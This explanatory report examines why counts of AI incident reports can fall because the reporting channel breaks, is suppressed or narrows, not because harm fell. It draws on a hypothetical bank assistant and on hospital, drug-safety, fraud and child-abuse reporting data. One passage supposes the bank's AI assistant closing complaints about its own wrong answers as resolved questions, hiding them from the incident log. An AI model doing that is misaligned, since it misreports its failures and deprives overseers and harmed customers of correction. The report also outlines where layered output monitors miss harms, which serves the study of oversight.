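# Detecting when falling incident reports mean a broken reporting channel rather than less harm

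## What does a count of incident reports measure?

An AI incident report records that an AI system has harmed someone or contributed to harm. Organisations that deploy AI systems gather these reports from users, staff and software that screens the system's answers, and track the monthly total. The total may fall because the system is doing less harm, but it also falls when fewer people use the system, people stop reporting, software loses reports, or a new rule narrows what counts as an incident.

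A hypothetical bank uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about fees, payments and loans. In a month, the assistant holds 1,000,000 conversations and gives 2,000 harmful answers, such as quoting a wrong fee that causes a customer to lose money. These lead to about 111 complaints, of which 90% reach the bank's incident log, so the bank logs 100 reports. The next month it logs 60. A real bank would know how many conversations it had and how many reports it logged, but not how many harmful answers the assistant gave.

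An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or contributed to it. This is close to the OECD's definition in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which requires that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The report counts financial loss as harm to property, so the bank's 2,000 answers qualify. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when the assistant gives a wrong payment deadline and the customer happens to check it. The report classes near misses as "AI hazards" rather than incidents, and the OECD's later reporting template, in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), also separates the two. Other record-keepers mix them. For *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson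 (2024) consulted healthcare staff, regulators and people from other high-risk industries and found no clear agreement on what a near miss is.

It is also unsettled what counts as one incident. If the assistant gives 300 customers the same wrong overdraft fee, the bank could log 300 incidents or one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the questions that existing definitions leave open. The bank's figures count each harmful answer separately. If the bank began to merge repeats, its log would shrink without any reduction in harm to customers.

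### The formula

Three quantities fix the number of reports. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, here 1,000,000 conversations a month. The *harm rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure: 2,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.2%. The third quantity belongs to the *reporting channel*, which is everything between an incident and its entry in a log: the people who notice, the forms, the software and the reviewers. The *capture rate* is the share of incidents that end up in the log, here 100 out of 2,000, or 5%. Multiplied together they give the count:

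reports = exposure × harm rate × capture rate

For the first month, that is 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 100. The table lists four of the many possible explanations for the second month's 60.

| | Exposure | Harm rate | Capture rate | Harmful answers | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| Second month, safer assistant | 1,000,000 | 0.12% | 5% | 1,200 | 60 |
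| Second month, less use | 600,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 1,200 | 60 |
| Second month, weaker channel | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 2,000 | 60 |
| Second month, more harm and a much weaker channel | 1,000,000 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 4,000 | 60 |

Only the safer assistant is the success a manager would hope to find behind the figure. When use falls, fewer customers are harmed, but each conversation is as risky as before, so harm will rise again when customers return. In the last row, harm has doubled.

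The bank can adjust for exposure by dividing the number of reports by the number of conversations. The first month gives one report per 10,000 conversations. If use fell to 600,000 conversations in the second month, the rate is again one per 10,000, and the apparent improvement disappears. The bank can do this because it has its own usage figures, which outsiders often lack. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, under which the US road-safety regulator collects crash reports on automated vehicles, does not require companies to state how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so the published counts are not adjusted for exposure. Even for the bank, a conversation is only a rough unit of exposure. If customers move from asking about opening hours to asking about mortgages, the opportunities for harm grow while the number of conversations stays the same.

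The result of the division is the harm rate multiplied by the capture rate, and the total alone is not enough to separate the two. The FDA, the US drug regulator, likewise warns that its side effect reports cannot establish how often a side effect occurs, and that publicity or a drug's time on the market can influence how many people report.

The formula also holds only if each log entry is a separate real incident. If the log contains false alarms and duplicates, the formula needs another term for them, and the total can fall just because someone removed them.

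### The stages of capture

A capture rate of 5% can occur without a gross failure at any one stage, because an incident has to pass several stages to reach the log and some drop out at each. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists such stages for public incident databases, and six adapted from that list also fit a deployer's log. Someone has to notice the harm and attribute it to the AI, not to a misprint or their own misreading. A record has to exist, such as a saved transcript. Someone has to pass the record on, the team that keeps the log has to receive it, and a reviewer has to judge it in scope.

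The capture rate is the product of the shares of incidents that get through each stage. Each share is calculated only from the incidents that passed the previous stage, so the product is exact even if the stages are not independent. The table shows invented shares that fit the bank's first month, alongside a second month in which a slightly smaller share gets through every stage.

| Stage | Share through, first month | Incidents left | Share through, second month | Incidents left |
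|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 25% | 500 | 23% | 460 |
| Attributed to the AI | 60% | 300 | 55% | 253 |
| Recorded | 74% | 222 | 68% | 172 |
| Passed on | 50% | 111 | 46% | 79 |
| Received | 95% | 105 | 87% | 69 |
| Judged in scope | 95% | 100 | 87% | 60 |

No share drops by more than eight percentage points, and a manager who looked at any one of them might not be concerned. Together, the drops take the capture rate from 5% to 3%, because each of the six stages lets through about 92% of what it used to, and 0.92 to the sixth power is about 0.61. Because the shares multiply, repairing only some of the stages has a limited effect. If the bank made its last two stages perfect, the first month's log would hold 111 reports and still miss the other 1,889 harmful answers.

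Epidemiologists have long worked with chains like this. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which 90% of infected people have symptoms, 60% of those see a doctor, and the notification system records 55% of those. Although each rate is above 50%, there are about 3.4 infections for each recorded case. The paper uses "underreporting" only for patients who saw a doctor but went unrecorded, and "under-ascertainment" for infected people who never saw one. A wider definition suits an incident log, where *underreporting* means any capture rate below 100%, whatever the reason.

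The reporting chain can also lose a much larger share of cases for one kind of harm than for another. Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, used survey figures in which 18% of people with non-bloody diarrhoea sought care and 19% of those gave a stool sample, leaving about 3% of cases before any laboratory testing. For bloody diarrhoea the figures were 35% and 36%, leaving about 13%.

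A single capture rate is an average over different kinds of harm, so it can change when the mix changes. Suppose 200 of the bank's 2,000 harmful answers cause large losses and the other 1,800 cause small ones, and the log captures 32% of the large losses and 2% of the small ones. That gives 64 + 36 = 100 reports. If the large losses then fell to 75 and nothing else changed, the log would contain 24 + 36 = 60 reports. The bank would have far fewer of its worst cases, but only 6% fewer harmful answers overall. The capture rate would have fallen from 5% to 3.2%, although every part of the channel worked as it did before.

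### Complaints, flags and staff reports

The bank's 100 reports all come from user complaints. A deployer can also log staff reports and automated flags on the system's outputs. Each of these three channels loses incidents in different places.

Many harms are lost in the early stages, before anyone complains. A customer who reads a wrong fee in a fluent answer has no reason to doubt it, and may find out weeks later or never. One who does spot the loss on a statement may blame the bank's prices. If the app has not kept the transcript, the customer has little evidence. Then the customer has to find the form and decide that €15 is worth the trouble. The bank controls only the last two stages, in which the form's software has to deliver the complaint and a reviewer has to accept that it concerns the assistant. Complaints are still hard to replace. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployers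 may be able to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, only through reports from the people affected.

Automated flags do not depend on the customer. Sidhu and colleagues describe a system that usually has several layers. Fast filters and classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and harmful, screen inputs and outputs during the conversation. Slower classifiers that need more computing power re-examine what the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the real-time layer cannot detect. In this channel, an incident counts as noticed when a classifier flags it. Attribution is easy because the text came from the assistant, and the system stores the record automatically. One weakness is that a classifier that screens for abusive or dangerous text will pass a wrong fee, which looks just like a right one. Another is triage, because a more sensitive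 classifier catches more but also overwhelms the people who review its alerts. A flag also marks a bad answer even if the customer ignored it, so some flags are near misses, and a bank that adds flags to complaints is combining different kinds of events in one count.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how much automated monitoring misses. It covers incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The false-alarm rate was also higher, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Most of the incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments, so the figures do not apply directly to harmful answers. But users often had to report the incidents most like the bank's, in which the model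 returned invalid output.

A staff report starts with whoever learns of the harm, and the hard stage is tracing that harm to its cause. A call-centre worker who hears from a customer about an unexpected charge has to think to ask where the customer got the wrong figure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes offers generic advice when request limits block the lookup. A worker who hears only the customer's side cannot tell that this happened without the agent's activity logs. The worker then has to write the case up and pass it on, perhaps through a manager, to a team that may be the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that many of the generative-AI incidents had to be reassigned to another team, which they attributed to the large share reported by people.

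One wrong fee can produce a complaint, a flag and a staff report. If the bank adds up its counts of all three without matching the records, it counts the same harm three times.

### Broken channels, suppressed channels and changed thresholds

A *broken channel* is one whose capture rate has fallen because of a technical or procedural fault. Suppose the bank updates its phone app and accidentally breaks the complaint form, so that it thanks customers but doesn't send their complaints. Perhaps nobody knows about the fault. Complaints made through the website still arrive. If 40% of complaints come from the app, about 67 of the 111 get through, and 60 are logged after the usual losses.

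In a *suppressed channel* the capture rate has fallen because people are deterred or blocked from reporting, or rewarded for not reporting. Suppose the bank ties its call-centre managers' bonuses partly to a low incident count. The managers start to settle complaints by phone with a small refund and close them without logging them. They settle 44 of the 111 complaints this way, and the log again shows 60. An engineer would find no fault in the software. A channel can also be suppressed unintentionally, for example if the bank moves the complaint form four menus deep to tidy up its app and customers give up looking for it.

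The *reporting threshold* is how serious an event must be before staff have to report it. Suppose the bank decides that losses under €20 no longer need an entry, and 40 of the first month's 100 reports were below that line. With the same harm and equally diligent staff, the second month has 60 reports. The new rule may be sensible, and unlike a broken form or a bonus scheme, it is usually written down. But comparing the two months without accounting for it would wrongly suggest an improvement, since the first month would also have had 60 reports under the new rule. The bank also has to keep its definition of an incident fixed. If it still counts small losses as incidents, the capture rate falls, which correctly reflects that a smaller share of incidents is being reported. If it drops them from the definition, the capture rate may hardly change, and the measured harm rate falls even though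 the harm is the same.

An amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order that took effect in June 2025 added a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, and ended the general requirement that several companies report the same crash. Both changes lower the number of reports that a given set of crashes produces, so the raw count could fall after that date even if the vehicles crashed as often as before.

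## How much harm goes unreported, and why?

To measure a capture rate, researchers must find harm without relying on reports. In medicine they usually read patients' records. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did this on a national scale for *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The office randomly sampled 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records. Physicians then read the suspicious ones and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

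HHS OIG described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system there had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%). All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because hospitals may have withheld some entries or missed them when searching for reports about two years old.

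*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025) repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals gave information on 266 of them. The hospitals had captured 94 of these (35%) and missed 49%. HHS OIG could not tell whether they had captured the other 16%, as Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* notes, so the capture rate in the sample lies between 35% and 51%.

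Some of the drop in missed events, from 86% to 49%, may come from counting more channels rather than from staff being more willing to report. HHS OIG sees the drop as a sign of improvement, but in 2012 it asked about incident reporting systems, and in the follow-up it also asked about "other surveillance systems". Record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

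An event recorded in a hospital's own log can still go unreported to regulators. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state systems but reported 5. In one case, staff thought a patient already had a bowel infection on admission, but the reviewing physicians found that it developed more than three days later. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

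Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...*, found that voluntary reports captured a much smaller share of harm at hospitals that had invested heavily in safety. They compared three ways of finding harm, using 795 patient records from three large US hospitals. The first two were the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems and a set of government indicators that software computes from discharge codes. In the third, the "trigger tool", trained reviewers searched each record for clues such as an abnormal laboratory result or an antidote, investigated each clue, and had a physician confirm the result. The three methods together found 393 events: 354 by the trigger tool, 35 by the indicators and 4 by voluntary reports. According to a breakdown in American Medical News (2011), none of the four voluntary reports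 concerned a death, although the other two methods each found four deaths.

At one of the three hospitals, the team checked the methods against a more exhaustive review of everything known about each patient. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, and the voluntary system identified none. The review could find only harm that had been written down, so the team regards its totals as minimums. Similarly, a study of a large Texas health system (summarised in AHRQ PSNet, 2014) found that voluntary reports and the government indicators would have revealed under 5% of the adverse events that arose in hospital.

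### Outside hospitals

Doctors and pharmacists can report suspected drug side effects to national or regional systems. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many were in the reporting system. The median study found that 94% were missing, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. In five studies of general practice, the median share missing was 95% for all side effects but 80% for serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was still 95% for serious ones.

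The measured reporting rate for workplace injuries is comparatively high. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about injuries each year, and researchers in Washington State matched the survey against workers' compensation claims from 2002 to 2011. *An update on SOII undercount research activities* (Gunter, 2016) reports that about 70% of the eligible claims appeared in the survey, with fractures and bruises more likely to appear than sprains and strains. The 70% overstates how well the survey captures all injuries, because the researchers started from injuries for which a worker had already filed a claim. Someone had already noticed those injuries, attributed them to work and recorded them. The comparison leaves out injuries for which the worker never filed a claim.

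Fraud is closer to the bank's situation, since the person harmed is a customer who has to decide whether to complain. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) used surveys of people's experiences of fraud from 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases the victim complained to someone beyond family and friends, but only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles disputes with companies. So most victims who complained did so somewhere a regulator would not see.

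Legal cases suggest an even lower reporting rate. In *What Determines Consumer Complaints?*, Raval (2016) matched lists of victims from fraud cases with a federal complaint database. One case had 12,311,307 victims and 4,271 complaints, or about one for every 2,900 victims. Part of the gap between this and Anderson's 4.8% may arise because a survey finds people who know they were cheated, while a list from a legal case can include people who never noticed the charge.

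| Setting | How researchers found the harm | Channel they checked | Capture rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2008 | Record review | Incident reporting systems | 14% | HHS OIG |
| US hospitals, 2018 | Record review | Incident reporting and other surveillance | 35–51% | HHS OIG |
| Three US hospitals, 2004 | Three methods combined | Voluntary reports | 1% | Classen and colleagues |
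| Drug side effects, 12 countries | Intensive data collection | Spontaneous reports | 6% (median) | Hazell and Shakir |
| Washington State injuries, 2002–2011 | Compensation claims | National employer survey | About 70% | Gunter |
| US consumer fraud, 2005–2017 | Surveys of consumers | Complaints to government or a Better Business Bureau | 4.8% | Anderson |

The invented bank's 5% reporting rate is well within this range. A rate that low makes a log very sensitive to small changes in reporting behaviour. Of the bank's 2,000 harmful answers, 1,900 are missing from the log. If another 40 go missing, which is 2% of the total, the log falls by 40%, from 100 to 60. If the bank captured 70% of its incidents, it would log 1,400, and another 560 would have to go missing to produce the same fall.

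### Why people do not report

For its 2012 hospital review, HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported each unreported event. The most common explanation, given for 62% of all events, was that staff had not thought the event was reportable because there was no obvious error, or because the harm was a known side effect, minor, or frequent. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Another 25% of events were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. The administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would report them. If staff had reported all of these, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%.

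These are managers' guesses about other people's reasons, made long after the event, but the follow-up review found much the same. For 46% of the events that hospitals missed, staff did not consider the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies, nearly all of them surveys of health workers. For each reason for underreporting, the table gives the number of studies in which it came up and the average share of respondents in those studies who said it affected their reporting.

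| Reason for not reporting a side effect | Studies (of 65) | Respondents, average |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 56 | 37.8% |
| Lack of time, effort or interest | 55 | 33.3% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are already well understood | 30 | 28.6% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 26.9% |
| No reporting form to hand | 22 | 37.4% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% |
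| Belief that one case adds nothing | 18 | 23.5% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 6 | 29.4% |

The number of studies that mention a reason depends partly on which questions the researchers asked. Only six studies mention a lack of feedback, but in those studies respondents cited it more often than respondents elsewhere cited fear of a lawsuit, which appears in three times as many studies. Respondents cited not having a form about as often as not knowing the rules. We can't tell from these figures how many reports each reason prevents, because people who give a reason in a survey may have had few side effects to report.

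The belief that nothing will change has some basis. Of the 40 events that staff reported in the 2012 hospital review, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change of policy. In the follow-up, HHS OIG had enough information to trace what happened after 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of them, and 11 of those investigations led to an improvement. After a few years of this, a nurse may reasonably decide to stop filling in forms and spend the time on other work.

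Incentives are harder to study, since few managers would tell an interviewer that they hide injuries to protect a bonus. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting*, Wuellner and Bonauto (2014) avoided relying on such admissions. They matched the employer survey with compensation claims to see which Washington workplaces had left injuries out, then interviewed the record keepers at 110 workplaces about their practices. Among workplaces with missing injuries, 33% used injury data to judge the job performance of supervisors or of the record keepers themselves, compared with 13% of workplaces that had reported everything.

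Only 11 of the 110 workplaces followed all four of the recordkeeping rules that Wuellner and Bonauto checked, so confusion about the rules was almost universal. But compliance with any one rule did not differ significantly between workplaces that had left injuries out and those that had not. The two groups did differ in their use of injury data in performance reviews and in shift work: 71% of the workplaces with missing injuries ran several shifts, compared with 43% of the others. This evidence is weak because the difference in performance reviews rests on about two dozen workplaces, fewer than half of the workplaces contacted agreed to take part, and an association does not prove that the incentive caused employers to leave injuries out. But it comes from records of what employers left out, whereas most research on motives relies on what people say about themselves.

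Simple mistakes also cause underreporting. When Washington researchers asked employers about 171 claims that seemed to be missing from the survey, they traced 45% to errors in the employer's injury log, such as a misunderstood rule or information that never reached the record keeper, and another 15% to errors in filling in the survey. About a third were not clear omissions, because the two systems define or record an injury differently.

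Reporting also varies with who suffers the harm. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimates, from the overlap between two injury registers, that 22.6% of injuries to workers in insecure jobs went unreported, compared with 15% for standard employees. Either fear of losing the job or not knowing the reporting procedure would explain the gap. Anderson found that more educated fraud victims were more likely to complain. A deployer whose product spreads to users who are less educated or in less secure jobs could therefore see fewer complaints per incident, even if no individual user had become less willing to complain.

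### Do more reports mean a safer organisation?

Many people who work on patient safety take a high reporting rate as a good sign that a hospital's staff notice problems and trust their managers, and a low rate as a sign that staff are afraid or have given up. Others read a high rate as a warning, because they see each report as evidence that something went wrong. Some of the administrators HHS OIG interviewed for its 2012 review said that a rise in reports of one kind of event could mean either more events or better reporting.

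The measured capture rates help explain the appeal of the first view. At the three hospitals that Classen and colleagues studied, the share of admissions with an adverse event ranged only from 29% to 36%, whereas capture rates in the middle half of the studies of drug side effects varied ninefold, from 2% to 18%. These figures come from different settings. But if organisations generally differ much more in the share of harm they capture than in how much harm they do, ranking them by number of reports will mostly show how willing they are to report.

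Hospitals that are more willing to report incidents are not necessarily safer. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), Howell and colleagues analysed reports that English hospitals had sent to a national system. They found no significant correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality or its patients' satisfaction. Hospitals with more reports did have fewer litigation claims, which fits the idea that openness helps but could have other causes. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

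Despite that finding, reporting may still be useful, and hospitals that report more may still be safer. Classen and colleagues point out that mortality reflects only the most extreme events and is unsuitable for judging the effect of a safety programme. A hospital could prevent many infections and falls without a visible change in its death rate. But the English data on mortality and patient satisfaction provide no evidence that a high reporting rate means a hospital is safe, so anyone who claims it does needs other evidence.

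An extremely low rate deserves more suspicion. HHS OIG found that US home health agencies had left 55% of falls with major injury out of the patient assessments where they had to record them. Home Health & Hospice Week's *HHAs Called On The Carpet For Seriously Underreporting Falls* warned agencies that a very low fall rate might now become a red flag. A September 2025 review in HHS OIG's list of its work on *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of such falls. All of these falls had put the patient in hospital, so uncertainty about what counts as harm is unlikely to explain most of the missing reports.

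This is a reason for a deployer not to compare its count with another company's. The bank can more reliably compare its own log from month to month, since many influences on reporting, such as the layout of its forms and the habits of its staff, usually change slowly. But the comparison still depends on those influences staying the same between the two months.

### Raising the capture rate

Researchers have less evidence on how to get people to report harm than on how rarely they report it. A Cochrane review by Parmelli and colleagues, *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (2012), found only four eligible studies and concluded that they were too limited to support any advice for practice. More evidence exists on the reporting of drug side effects. García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which workshops or lectures increased reporting, and others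 in which the increase then faded. They recommend repeating the training periodically.

A temporary increase of this kind can produce a misleading fall when it fades. Suppose the bank trains its call-centre staff to recognise and log wrong answers from the assistant, and the capture rate rises from 5% to 7%. With 2,000 harmful answers a month, the number logged rises from 100 to 140. If staff gradually return to their old habits over the next six months, the number falls back to 100. A manager who started the chart in the month after the training would see a fall of 29% with no change in harm.

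HHS OIG has focused more on definitions. For its 2012 review, it interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals and found that none had a list of events that staff had to report. It recommended that federal agencies create one, and in the follow-up it again asked them to agree on common definitions of harm. A list would help most with events that staff did not see as reportable, the largest group of missing events in the 2012 review. It would do less for the 25% that staff already knew how to report. For those, a shorter form or a reply to each report seems more promising, given what health workers say about time and feedback. Legal protection may also help people who fear a lawsuit.

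Automated detection can also raise the capture rate without persuading anyone to report, as suggested by the share of events that record reviews and monitoring flagged in the 2018 hospital sample. Software could search the bank's transcripts for quoted fees and compare them with the official price list, which would find wrong fees that no customer had noticed. The count would rise sharply in the month the search began, so the bank would need to keep those entries separate from complaints to preserve the older series.

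### Reporting harm from AI products

The rates of underreporting in hospitals and workplaces do not apply to AI products, but most of the causes do. A wrong answer that reads well resembles the harms hospital staff tend to miss, which involve no obvious error. AI products also have some difficulties of their own.

Some harm may go unreported as AI harm because the person affected doesn't know an AI was involved. Suppose a bank's staff use an AI assistant to draft emails, which they send under their own names. A customer who receives an email stating the wrong fee will complain about the employee. Unless the reviewer checks how the employee wrote the email, they will file the complaint as a staff error and it will never enter the AI incident log. Telling customers when an AI helped write a message would reduce this underreporting. Marking AI-drafted messages in the bank's own records would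 also reduce it, without depending on customers to read a disclosure.

Complaints can also go unrecorded when the company uses the same assistant to receive them. A customer who writes "you told me the wrong fee" in the chat window may get an apology, or a fuller explanation that repeats the wrong fee, and the software can then close the conversation as an answered question. Suppose 55 of the bank's 111 monthly complaints begin in the chat window and, after an update, the assistant closes 44 of them in this way. Then 67 complaints go forward and 60 appear in the log. On the bank's chart, this drop looks the same as one caused by the assistant making fewer mistakes. An employee would have this effect on the log only if the same person both gave the advice and handled all the complaints about it.

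People also tend to complain to whoever is closest. Most of the fraud victims in Anderson's study who complained to someone beyond family and friends did not go to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. Similarly, a customer who loses money because of a bank's AI assistant will probably contact the bank or a card company rather than the firm that built the underlying model. That firm could receive almost no complaints about a fault that its business customers hear about every day.

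Finally, the form has to be easy to find and finish. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because Facebook and Instagram did not give users an easy way to flag illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The Commission objected to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", which are interface designs that confuse or discourage users. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting options. It can respond to the findings before any final decision.

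The Commission's case concerns illegal posts, but a deployer can make the same mistakes with a form for reporting harmful AI answers. If the form asks for the date, the answer's exact wording and an account number, many customers with a €15 loss will give up. The assistant's software already holds all three, so a button beside each answer could attach them automatically, and the customer would only have to describe what went wrong.

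## When reports fell in practice, had the harm fallen too?

In most of the cases below, there is no good evidence that harm fell along with reports. Something in the reporting channel changed at about the same time, and in several cases that change explains most of the missing reports.

| Case | What happened to the count | What else changed | Had the harm fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online child abuse reports in the US, 2023–2024 | Down 43%, or 19% after a correction for merged reports | Facebook encrypted its Messenger chats | No evidence that it had |
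| The same reports concerning the EU, after December 2020 | Down 58% | Facebook stopped scanning messages | No evidence that it had |
| The same reports to German police, after April 2026 | Down slightly | A law allowing scanning expired, but large companies kept scanning | Unknown |
| Florida's child abuse hotline, spring 2020 | 27% below the expected number | Schools closed | Perhaps for the most severe abuse |
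| England's patient safety database, 2021–2024 | Down as hospitals left it | Hospitals moved to a new database | The count cannot show it |
| Tesla's crash reports to the US regulator | Too low until late reports arrived | Tesla's data collection failed | No evidence that it had |
| Complaints about Tesla cars braking unexpectedly, 2022–2026 | Down about 99% | Tesla updated the software, and publicity faded | Probably, by an unknown amount |

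### The US CyberTipline

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Online platforms send about 99% of these reports. US law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but not to look for it, so the number of reports depends heavily on how much platforms choose to search.

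The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. In *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer told Congress that more than half of the fall came from a change in counting. In 2024 NCMEC began to let large platforms "bundle" related reports, so that a meme shared by thousands of users could arrive as a small set of reports. Only Meta, which has historically sent the most reports, used the feature, starting in March 2024. NCMEC expected the total to drop.

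A bundled report still lists every user and incident, so NCMEC could correct for bundling by counting incidents, and it counted 29.2 million in 2024. If each report in 2023 stood for one incident, as NCMEC's comparison assumes, incidents fell by 7 million, or 19%. If the invented bank's log had shrunk in the same proportions, it would have dropped from 100 entries to 57, but those 57 would cover 81 incidents. Merging would explain 24 of the 43 missing entries, and the bank would still have to explain the other 19.

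Souras gives three explanations for the missing 7 million reports. The smallest is that in November 2024 Meta stopped reporting a handful of images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition of child pornography. NCMEC estimates that this removed at most 100,000 to 200,000 reports. Another is that Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each sent at least 20% fewer reports than in 2023, though NCMEC doesn't know why.

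After adjusting for bundling and for the images that Meta stopped reporting, NCMEC found that Facebook had reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023. NCMEC considers encryption the most likely cause. Meta began encrypting Facebook Messenger chats end to end by default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so Meta's software can no longer check its images for abuse. The reports are lost at the first stage of capture because nobody at the company notices the material.

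Whatever changed at Facebook explains nearly all of the remaining fall of 7 million. Reports from all other platforms combined fell by only about 0.1 million, so increases at some of them must have roughly cancelled the declines at Google and the other four.

The timing and size of the drop fit encryption, and the mechanism is clear. Souras goes further and states that the decrease does not mean fewer crimes are occurring. The CyberTipline's figures alone cannot establish that, since some offenders may have left Facebook or shared less there. A stronger test would compare monthly reports from Messenger during the rollout with reports from parts of Facebook that Meta can still scan. If encryption caused the fall, Messenger reports would drop as the rollout advanced, while reports from the other parts would not. That result would explain the missing reports but would not measure how much abuse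 now takes place in encrypted chats.

Meta defended its plan in 2023, before the rollout, arguing that it could still find offenders through suspicious behaviour, unencrypted parts of accounts and users' reports. It expected to keep sending more reports than its peers. That prediction doesn't conflict with NCMEC's figures, because a company that starts far ahead can send millions fewer reports and still send the most. Souras supports encryption to protect privacy, but objects to making it the default without safeguards for children.

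The total rose to 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, but this doesn't show that detection recovered. More than 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible abuse material in AI training data, and they contained nothing about an offender or victim that police could use. Without them the total is about 20.2 million, slightly below 2024. Reports of online enticement, in which someone contacts a child online for sexual purposes, also rose from 546,000 to 1.4 million after a 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required platforms to report it. Excluding both groups, reports fell from about 20.0 million to 18.8 million.

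Bundling may again explain some of that further fall, since Meta bundled its reports for only ten months of 2024. NCMEC's 2025 report gives no incident total to compare with the 29.2 million, so outsiders can't extend the corrected series.

The REPORT Act also shows how far a count can rise. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) records 8,480 platform reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes this twelvefold increase to the new duty to report and regards the higher number as more realistic.

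### Two lapses of the EU's scanning rule

The EU has twice left companies without specific legal permission to scan private messages for child abuse material. Reports fell sharply the first time and only slightly the second.

In December 2020, the EU's ban on monitoring messages without users' consent began to cover online messaging services, and Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU for child abuse material. Over the next 18 weeks, NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports concerning the EU. Abuse is very unlikely to have halved within weeks of a legal deadline, so the loss of scanning is by far the better explanation. Child-protection groups cited the fall in reports as a reason to restore scanning.

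The EU adopted a temporary exemption in 2021 that let companies scan voluntarily. It expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, had warned of a drastic drop in reports. But in late June, Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month from NCMEC. The numbers had declined slightly, but the BKA said that they regularly fluctuate and that it had so far found no concrete link to the end of the exemption.

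Critics of scanning took this as proof that the exemption was unnecessary. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party who had asked the government for the figures, said they disproved the government's warning that police would be flying blind. The figures contradict the prediction of a sudden collapse, although they cover less than three months. They don't show what happens when companies stop scanning, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced they would continue. According to Meister, the companies that kept scanning relied on other legal grounds, such as the Digital Services Act or their own terms of service. The largest companies mostly carried on in 2026, unlike the largest reporter in 2020, which changed its practice when the law changed.

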